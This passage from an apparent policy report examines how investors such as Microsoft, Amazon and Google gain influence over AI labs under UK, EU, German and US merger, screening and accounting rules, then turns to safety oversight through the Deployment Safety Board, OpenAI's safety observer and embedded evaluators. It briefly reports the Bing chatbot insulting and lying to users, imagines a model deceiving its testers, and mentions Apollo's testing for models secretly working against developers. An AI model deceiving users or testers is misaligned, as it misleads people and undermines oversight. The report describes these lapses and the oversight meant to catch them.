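- Controlling interest: the investor has outright voting control.

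"Policy" means how the company behaves in its market, including its strategy and commercial aims. If an investor moves to a higher level of control, the CMA can treat that as a new merger.

According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025), the CMA generally considers that a stake above 25% gives material influence, while 15% or, exceptionally, even less can be enough. British companies need 75% of the votes cast to pass a special resolution, such as a change to their constitution, so anyone with more than 25% can block one. A smaller stake can be enough when some shareholders don't vote. If holders of only 60% of the shares vote, an investor with 16% casts 26.7% of the votes and can block the resolution. At that turnout, an investor with 31% casts 51.7% and wins every ordinary vote, which looks like de facto control.

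Influence can also come from board seats, loans or supply contracts. The law firm Ashurst notes that the potential to influence a company's commercial strategy is enough, even if the investor has not done so.

The CMA also needs a link to the UK. In 2024 this meant that the lab had UK turnover above £70 million, or that the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service there. The CMA has four months to refer a deal for an in-depth investigation, starting from the deal or from when the important facts become public, whichever is later.

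### Why the CMA could not review Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA agreed that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. It had not investigated then because the AI industry was young and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. In February 2023, Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about the new agreement. The CMA thought Microsoft's level of influence had not changed, and again did not investigate. By the time it opened its inquiry in December 2023, it could act only if Microsoft's influence had increased to de facto control.

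According to the decision, Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements let it appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit board, but it chose never to do so. It is harder to explain why Microsoft gave up the right in the 2023 agreement, under which it invested $10 billion.

The CMA gave the observer seat little weight. It treated the end of the seat in July 2024 and the growth of the nonprofit's board from four members to ten as signs that Microsoft's influence had limits. It described Microsoft's vetoes as mostly typical protections for a financial investor. But OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over the planned restructuring to gain more influence, and the CMA thought that doing so would be consistent with a high degree of influence.

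Computing supply mattered more to the CMA, which found that Microsoft could use its control of OpenAI's computing to put "significant pressure" on the lab. Six weeks before the decision, Microsoft replaced its exclusivity over most new computing capacity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI also announced Stargate, a $100 billion computing project with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX. The CMA relied particularly on these changes when it concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

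It also examined Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology and Microsoft's say over how OpenAI sold that technology. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with another company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, but the published text doesn't establish that Microsoft stopped it. Apple approached OpenAI in the same period about adding ChatGPT features to its devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content with that deal.

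The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but not the power to determine its policy, since OpenAI had found other investors, computing suppliers and partners, sometimes against Microsoft's interests. This is a fair reading of their relationship in March 2025. The case for de facto control would have been stronger in December 2023, when OpenAI still depended on Microsoft for all its computing. The inquiry lasted 15 months, which gave the two companies plenty of time to change the arrangement under review, whether or not the inquiry was their reason for doing so.

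Both companies also had reasons to choose their arguments carefully. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence. In September 2024, when OpenAI wanted better terms from Microsoft, it described the ways Microsoft could influence five critical inputs to its business. The CMA relied on internal documents as well as these submissions, but it redacted most of what they contained.

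### Mistral and Anthropic

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) found that Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral, because it had bought only €15 million of bonds that would convert into less than 1% of the company. Microsoft also had no veto or board seat, and it supplied a fairly small part of Mistral's computing.

The Mistral decision shows how the CMA tests whether a supplier has gained influence over a lab. It looks for a contract that makes the lab dependent, for example by locking it into one supplier or restricting how it sells its technology. Mistral was not dependent on Microsoft because it also bought computing from other companies and sold its models through Amazon's cloud.

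The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes a side letter, first signed in October 2022, that gave Google a right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA learned of the letter only in April 2024, while looking into Amazon's investment.

The CMA accepted that a consultation right could help give an investor material influence. It thought Google's right was unlikely to do so on its own, partly because other investors had the same or similar rights and their interests might differ. It found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google in practice. Google had no votes or board seat, and Anthropic had told the CMA that, to its knowledge, none of the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust had worked at Google.

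The CMA concluded that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic, even considering its role as a supplier. Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud provider, and Google's contracts did not require Anthropic to get Google's consent for anything important. Google and Anthropic were often in contact, but mostly about technical matters.

The CMA did not decide the same question for Amazon. According to its *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, it had no power to review the deal whatever the answer, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the two companies did not reach 25% of any UK market.

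Amazon also had a right that Google is not publicly known to have had. Anthropic had to notify Amazon first of any potential change of control and give it a certain time to make a counteroffer. This is weaker than a veto, but it would give Amazon early knowledge of a takeover and might discourage other bidders, who would know that Amazon could afford to outbid them. It is unclear whether the right survived Anthropic's listing.

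| Partnership | Decision | Material influence? | Why the CMA could not review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | May 2024 | No | Too little influence |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | Left open | Too little UK business |
| Google–Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Too little influence |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | Yes, since 2019 | No move up to de facto control, and too late for 2019 |

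None of these decisions approved a partnership as good for competition. The CMA wrote in the OpenAI case that its lack of jurisdiction did not mean there were no competition concerns.

### How the British position may change

Google is no longer clearly Anthropic's secondary computing supplier, as it was in 2024, because Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Google is now larger than its commitment to Amazon and ends sooner. But Anthropic now also buys computing from Microsoft, and having several large suppliers makes it easier to refuse any one of them. Its listing also gave it many more sources of money.

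An investment in Anthropic can probably no longer avoid CMA review on the ground that the company does too little business in the UK. The turnover threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025, but Anthropic's UK sales have almost certainly passed that. Parliament also added a test for very large buyers, which lets the CMA review a deal if one company has at least 33% of a UK market and more than £350 million of UK turnover, and the other has some connection to the UK. Google would meet the first part through its search engine alone.

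If Google's $10 billion purchase in November 2026 gave it material influence for the first time, the CMA would have until about March 2027 to refer it. A referral seems unlikely because the new shares carry no vote and barely changed Google's percentage. There is no known CMA inquiry into the purchase.

The British government also wants to make the test more predictable, and in January 2026 it proposed replacing the CMA's open-ended assessment with a closed list of factors. According to Willkie's *Government Proposes Reset of the UK’s Competition Regime* (2026), these include a 15% shareholding, board rights, vetoes and access to confidential strategic information. The CMA supported the change in *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* and asked for no extra factors. In May the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright reported that the government planned to make the change through a Competition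 Reform Bill, although it had not yet published its formal response to the consultation.

A closed list would help investors, because the CMA could no longer look for "any other" source of influence, as it did with Anthropic. But if the list included access to confidential information, an observer seat would become riskier for an investor that is also a rival of the lab. The CMA could count what the observer learned towards a finding of influence, without having to show that she had persuaded anyone.

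### The European Commission and the German cartel office

The EU's merger rules apply only if an investor gains lasting control, meaning it can exercise "decisive influence" over the company. A minority investor can have such influence if it can veto the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers. Vetoes over a merger, a dissolution or a change to the company's constitution normally don't count, because they only protect the investment. Microsoft's known vetoes at OpenAI were of this protective kind.

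In January 2024, the European Commission began checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment. By May, Fortune (2024) reported that the partnership was set to avoid a formal EU investigation because it fell short of a takeover. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, confirmed in June that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. She said the Commission was still asking whether the exclusivity terms harmed competitors. EU antitrust law can address such harm without a change of control.

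No formal case on those terms is known, and there is much less reason for one now that Microsoft has given up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's API. The Commission also has less power to review smaller deals since September 2024, when the EU's highest court ruled in a case about Illumina that national authorities cannot refer a merger to the Commission if they have no power to review it themselves.

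Germany has a lower threshold for reviewing investments than the EU. Its cartel office, the Bundeskartellamt, can review an investment that gives one company "competitively significant influence" over another, even if the stake is small. In November 2023, two days before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the office announced that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It thought Microsoft probably had such influence, but had gained it in 2019, when OpenAI did not yet do substantial business in Germany. The office said it would have to look again if Microsoft increased its influence.

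The German and British authorities both measured OpenAI's local business around the time Microsoft gained influence over the company, when that business was close to zero. By the time OpenAI mattered to British and German customers, Microsoft's influence was no longer new. Merger rules designed this way will tend to miss early investments in labs, which are the ones that give an investor the most influence for its money.

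German law also covers purchases that bring an investor to 25% of a company's capital, whether or not the shares carry votes. Amazon would hold 23.6% of Anthropic, just below this threshold, if it converted all its notes. Microsoft passed the threshold in October 2025 with its 27% stake in OpenAI Group. It is unclear whether its exchange of old profit claims for shares counted as a new acquisition, and no German decision on the exchange is known.

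### What triggers US screening of foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It used to need evidence that the foreign investor could control the American company. A 2018 law extended its powers to some investments that do not give the investor control, and the detailed rules took effect in February 2020.

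Under those rules, CFIUS can review a stake of any size in a sensitive business if the foreign investor gets any of the following:

- a board seat, a board observer seat or the right to nominate someone for either
- access to "material nonpublic technical information"
- a say in important decisions about sensitive technology, data or infrastructure, other than by voting its shares

The rules therefore treat an observer exactly like a director. This makes sense for national security, because the government's main worry is what the investor might learn. US antitrust agencies have so far only argued that a court should do the same in some cases.

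Technical information means non-public knowledge needed to design, develop or make a critical technology, or knowledge of how critical infrastructure works. A lab's training methods could qualify. A foreign investor can receive quarterly accounts without triggering a review, because ordinary financial results are not technical information.

A sensitive business is one that works with critical technologies, certain infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Critical technologies are mostly those under US export controls, and whether they include a lab's models depends on rules that have changed more than once. The data test may be easier to meet, since it covers companies that hold certain kinds of data, such as health or location records, on more than a million people. The developer of a popular chatbot probably holds health data on that many people, because many users ask about their health.

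### What this means for foreign funds

Suppose a Gulf fund buys 0.5% of an AI lab and gets an observer seat. CFIUS can review the purchase if the lab is a sensitive business. It normally could not review an 8% purchase by another foreign fund that receives quarterly accounts and has no other rights, because that fund learns less about the lab.

Filing is usually voluntary, but CFIUS can open a review itself, even years later, and the president can order the investor to sell. Some investors must file beforehand, including buyers of certain export-controlled technology and companies with a large foreign-government owner that acquire at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business. A short filing takes about 30 days to assess and a full one can take 90 or more, which puts the investor at a disadvantage in a funding round that closes in three weeks.

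A foreign fund that wants to avoid a review can therefore buy shares without any right to attend board meetings or see technical information. It can also invest through a fund with an American manager, as long as it cannot control that fund's decisions or see the lab's technical information. Qualifying investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are exempt from the rules on non-controlling investments. SoftBank, from Japan, and MGX, from Abu Dhabi, cannot use that exemption.

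The chipmaker Cerebras and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, notified CFIUS of a plan for G42 to buy voting shares in Cerebras. In 2024 they changed the deal to non-voting shares, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared it. Even with non-voting shares, the purchase could have come under the rules if G42 had also received an observer seat or secret chip designs.

Labs can refuse investors for similar reasons. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, press reports said that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A company owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala bought about $500 million of the shares, which carried no voting rights.

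SoftBank has no known observer at OpenAI despite owning about 13% of it. CFIUS rules may be part of the reason, but neither company has said so. The rules don't affect Microsoft, Amazon, Google or Nvidia, because they are American. CFIUS would scrutinize a small Singaporean fund with an observer more closely than Amazon's joint work with Anthropic on chips. That is reasonable for a national security law, but it leaves competition concerns to other agencies.

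Britain has a separate screening law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which applies to buyers of any nationality. The government can examine a deal that gives the buyer material influence over a company active in the UK. Buyers must notify the government before their stake in certain British AI businesses rises above 25% of the shares or votes.

### Significant influence in accounting

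How an investor reports its stake in a company depends on how much influence it has there. Under US accounting rules, "significant influence" means the ability to affect a company's operating and financial policies without controlling them. An investor with at least 20% of the voting shares is presumed to have it, and one with less is presumed not to, but other evidence can overturn either presumption. That evidence includes board seats, participation in policy decisions, large transactions between the companies, exchanges of managers and the company's dependence on the investor's technology.

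An investor with significant influence over a company normally uses the equity method, recording its share of the company's profits and losses as its own. Without significant influence, it generally values the shares at a recent market or transaction price. Suppose an investor pays $10 billion for 25% of a lab. The lab then loses $8 billion in a year, while other investors trade its shares at twice the original price. Under the equity method, the investor records a $2 billion loss and values its stake at $8 billion. At the market price, it records a $10 billion gain and values the stake at $20 billion.

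Microsoft uses the equity method to account for its stake in OpenAI. Before the October 2025 restructuring, it held part of a limited liability company, and accounting rules often require the equity method for such interests even at 3% to 5%. It kept using the method after the restructuring gave it a 27% stake. The presumption that a 20% stake gives significant influence fits imperfectly here, because it is based on voting power and Microsoft has no vote on the appointment of directors. But OpenAI buys billions of dollars of computing from Microsoft, and Microsoft builds products on OpenAI's models. These ties are decent evidence of significant influence even without the presumption.

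Amazon and Google do not use the equity method for their stakes in Anthropic. Each owns less than 20% of the company and has no votes. Amazon's accounts treated its convertible notes as debt securities, recorded at their estimated value, and its non-voting preferred shares as an ordinary equity investment. Alphabet similarly recorded changes in the value of its Anthropic shares.

The difference had a large effect on reported profits. In the quarter to September 2025, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses cut its net income by $3.1 billion. Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on Anthropic for the same quarter, although Anthropic was also losing money. Earlier that year, Alphabet had reported a gain of about $8 billion on an unnamed private company, widely understood to be Anthropic.

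The equity method can produce gains too. In January 2026, Microsoft reported that OpenAI had added $7.6 billion to its net income in the previous quarter, mainly because of the restructuring. The profits or losses in these accounts may therefore be a poor guide to how well either lab is doing.

Amazon's accounting treatment is defensible but open to question. Anthropic has a very large cloud contract with Amazon and helps design Amazon's chips, and accountants count large transactions and technological dependence as signs of influence. If Amazon converted all its notes, it would own more than 20% of Anthropic. The presumption of influence would not apply, because the shares would still have no votes, but Amazon's auditors would probably examine the rest of the relationship much more closely.

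Anthropic's listing should make Amazon's and Google's profits more volatile, because its shares now have a daily market price. If both companies value their Class N shares at that price, a $10 fall would reduce Amazon's pre-tax profit by about $19 billion on the shares it already owns. This effect will first appear in their accounts for the last quarter of 2026.

Using the equity method gives the investor no new rights, but it helps outsiders because US accounting rules treat the two companies as related parties, which must disclose important transactions between them. Amazon and Google avoid that duty with Anthropic, so outsiders have to rely more on the contracts Anthropic published with its prospectus.

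### Which rights count under which test

The table's screening column applies when the investor is foreign and the lab is a sensitive business. Germany's test of competitively significant influence is closer to the British test than to the EU one.

| Right | UK material influence | EU lasting control | US foreign-investment screening | US accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board seat | Counts | Only if it lets the investor decide or block strategy | Triggers review | Strong sign of influence |
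| Observer seat | Counts a little | No | Triggers review | Weak sign |
| Consultation right | Can contribute | No | Only if it gives a real say over sensitive matters | Possible sign |
| Veto over budgets or strategy | Counts heavily | Yes | Only if it covers sensitive matters | Strong sign |
| Secret technical information | Can contribute | No | Triggers review | Little weight |
| Non-voting shares alone | Very little | No | No | No presumption of influence |
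| Exclusive computing supply | Counts if the lab depends on it | Rarely, and only with other links | Not by itself | Strong sign |

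## Investor access and safety oversight

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board in 2021 to review powerful models before either company released them. Microsoft later let people in India use GPT-4 through its Bing search engine before the board had reviewed it. No other strategic investor is known to have had a formal part in a lab's release decisions, so this case is the best evidence on whether investors' access makes those decisions safer.

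### Why an investor might make a lab more careful

A large investor can lose a great deal from a reckless release. If a disaster cut OpenAI's value by a fifth, Microsoft would lose $27 billion on paper, based on the October 2025 valuation of its stake. Microsoft also sells products under its own name that are built on OpenAI's models, so its customers would blame it too.

Many directors cannot understand a lab's test results, but Microsoft, Google and Amazon employ people who can. An observer from one of these companies could ask why managers had skipped a test or relaxed a safety threshold a week before launch. The observer would not have spent a year building the model, and the lab's chief executive could not fire her. The lab's own safety staff are in a weaker position. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 after the company disbanded her team, according to NeuronFeed,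 a news summary site.

### Why it might make a lab less careful

An investor's observer has no duty to the lab's mission, and the investor would bear only part of the harm from an accident. Suppose that releasing a model now, instead of in three months, adds a 1% chance of an accident causing $10 billion of damage. The investor would bear $500 million of this through its shares and contracts. On average, the extra risk costs the investor $5 million and everyone else $95 million. If waiting would cost the investor $20 million in sales, the investor will want the lab to release the model now, even if waiting would be better for the world as a whole.

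An investor has good reason to worry about scandals, lawsuits and stolen models, but less reason to worry about harm to the public. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, an OpenAI investor, did not think safety was the problem at OpenAI in November 2023.

Directors and managers may also be less candid in front of an investor. A safety manager might hesitate to write that a model had tried to deceive its testers if the investor reading the paper is also the lab's biggest customer. Directors might be less willing to delay a release if they worry that an investor with a rival model will use the news to launch first.

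Some evidence suggests that Microsoft wanted to move faster than OpenAI. According to TechYes, relaying a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's staff warned Microsoft against adding an unreleased version of GPT-4 to Bing too early. Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot in February 2023 anyway. Within days, users found that it could insult and lie to them, and Microsoft had to restrict its answers.

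But OpenAI has also hurried a release without pressure from an investor, so keeping investors out of the boardroom would not have prevented it. In 2024, some of its safety staff felt pressured to rush tests of GPT-4 Omni to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's own leaders, the Sun Journal reported. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

### The Deployment Safety Board

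OpenAI and Microsoft's joint board was called the Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI explained in 2023 that the board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability threshold, and that GPT-4 was the first such model. The board did not decide whether to train a model. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* adds that the board's reviews covered both a model's first release and later uses, and included finding out what the model could do.

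On paper, each company therefore had a say in the other's most important releases. It is unclear what happened if they disagreed, or whether the board continued after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

The test in India took place before GPT-4's public launch in March 2023. According to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarising a New Yorker investigation, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. Altman did not mention the test at a meeting of OpenAI's nonprofit board, and Tasha McCauley, then a director, heard about it informally afterwards. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

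Microsoft's account of the test changed. In February 2023 the company told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". A spokesman later told the New York Times that GPT-4 was not involved. Microsoft confirmed GPT-4's involvement only after the New Yorker published its investigation.

Campbell testified about the test at the Musk trial in 2026. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the test as one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023. If so, Microsoft's conduct contributed to the crisis that later led to its observer seat.

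The second dispute was inside OpenAI. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied about AI safety* (Peters) reports that she answered "No" when asked whether he was telling the truth. TokenFeed, another summary site, reports that she contacted Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and made sure the safety board reviewed the model anyway.

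Musk's lawyer Steven Molo gave a different version. According to Piedmont Exedra, he contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, apparently the same model, without a safety review. The jury never had to decide what had happened, but Murati's account is better evidence because she was directly involved and under oath, while Molo was asking an expert witness to assume certain facts. The expert, David Schizer, said a board could not accept such conduct from a chief executive.

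The Deployment Safety Board could stop a release only if someone submitted the model and both companies followed the board's decision. It had no power over training or models below the threshold. In practice, it also could not stop Microsoft in India, because Microsoft already had a copy of GPT-4 and its own servers to run it. There is no public record of any penalty.

The joint board was more useful in Murati's case, because she could insist on an agreed procedure instead of arguing with Altman about whether the model was safe. But that benefit came from having a formal review, which OpenAI could have set up without Microsoft. On the public record, Microsoft did more to evade the joint board than to make OpenAI careful. One partnership is limited evidence, though, and if Microsoft ever privately talked OpenAI out of a dangerous release, outsiders would probably not know.

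### An observer for safety

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is now OpenAI's observer for safety. He chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made his role a condition of not opposing the 2025 restructuring. The committee's chair must be a director of the Foundation and cannot be a director of OpenAI Group.

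Kolter has much broader rights than a typical investor's observer. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, he may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. He receives everything the directors regularly get, plus any other safety information they receive. The memorandum lists no grounds for excluding him, whereas the standard investor clause lets a company withhold trade secrets and legal advice.

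Kolter observes OpenAI Group's board and, like an investor's observer, owes the company no director's duties. He can therefore serve the Foundation's mission without also having to look after the company's shareholders.

Kolter has no vote at OpenAI Group, but his committee can require safety measures and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety-related actions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out matching conditions, including that OpenAI Group's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions.

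These conditions are fairly hard for OpenAI to drop. It cannot end the memorandum without California's written consent, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes about it. The Foundation can change the committee's authority, but it must tell the attorney general before making any important change.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. He was right that formal power alone proves little, and there is no known case of the committee halting a release. The committee's other members may also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

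Kolter also depends on what managers tell the board. He would not have learned of the Indian test through his observation rights, because Altman did not mention it to the directors.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators can examine a lab's work below board level. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give them "employee-like access", and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess, which would rule out all of Anthropic's strategic investors.

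Six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as its own risk staff do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories and decides which material falls into them.

In its first report under the wider access, published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR did about 15 interviews over 11 weeks and took no payment.

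The work revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates that outsiders could not have known about. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An investor that saw the private version would have had no reason, and probably no right, to publish the difference.

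However, readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report, and Anthropic declined. In a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy within a week. His request seems reasonable, because sharing the report with a committee that keeps it secret would not help Anthropic's rivals.

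OpenAI announced its own programme in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, was due to start six weeks of work in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and can refuse requests for more access, though Transluce may publish what OpenAI refused.

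Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objecting that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

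Goodfire's role is less independent, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the role looked a lot like contract work.

### How the roles compare

The first column describes the usual investor terms, since the full terms of Microsoft's former seat are private.

| | Investor's observer | Kolter at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
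|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | Board meetings and papers, except what the lab withholds | All board and committee meetings, and the directors' information | Internal tools, test scores and training data; interviews with staff | A handful of models, selected safety tests and records |
| Whom they serve | The investor | The Foundation and its mission | A nonprofit that reports to the public | A nonprofit that reports to the public |
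| May they publish? | No | No stated right | Yes, after redactions | Yes, after redactions, but no results on internal-only models |
| What can they block? | Nothing | Nothing alone; his committee can halt a release | Nothing | Nothing, but can complain to Kolter's committee |

Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has, and because METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. The first objection is stronger because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiner.

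Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that the labs also feared evaluators might take secrets to rivals, and that one proposal would bar anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Yet Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own shares in both labs, and an investor that sells its own AI models is surely a bigger risk to trade secrets than six METR employees.

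Microsoft may also have broader access at OpenAI than any evaluator. Its research licence covers models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. The evaluator Transluce negotiated access to at least one such model but cannot publish its results on it. The labs have accepted the risk of leaks from companies that provide money and computing power, so secrecy alone is a weak reason to give evaluators so much less access.

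Transluce, like an investor's observer, cannot require changes or stop a release. Its terms partly make up for this because Kolter's committee, which can do both, will receive Transluce's complete findings, including anything OpenAI redacts from the public version.
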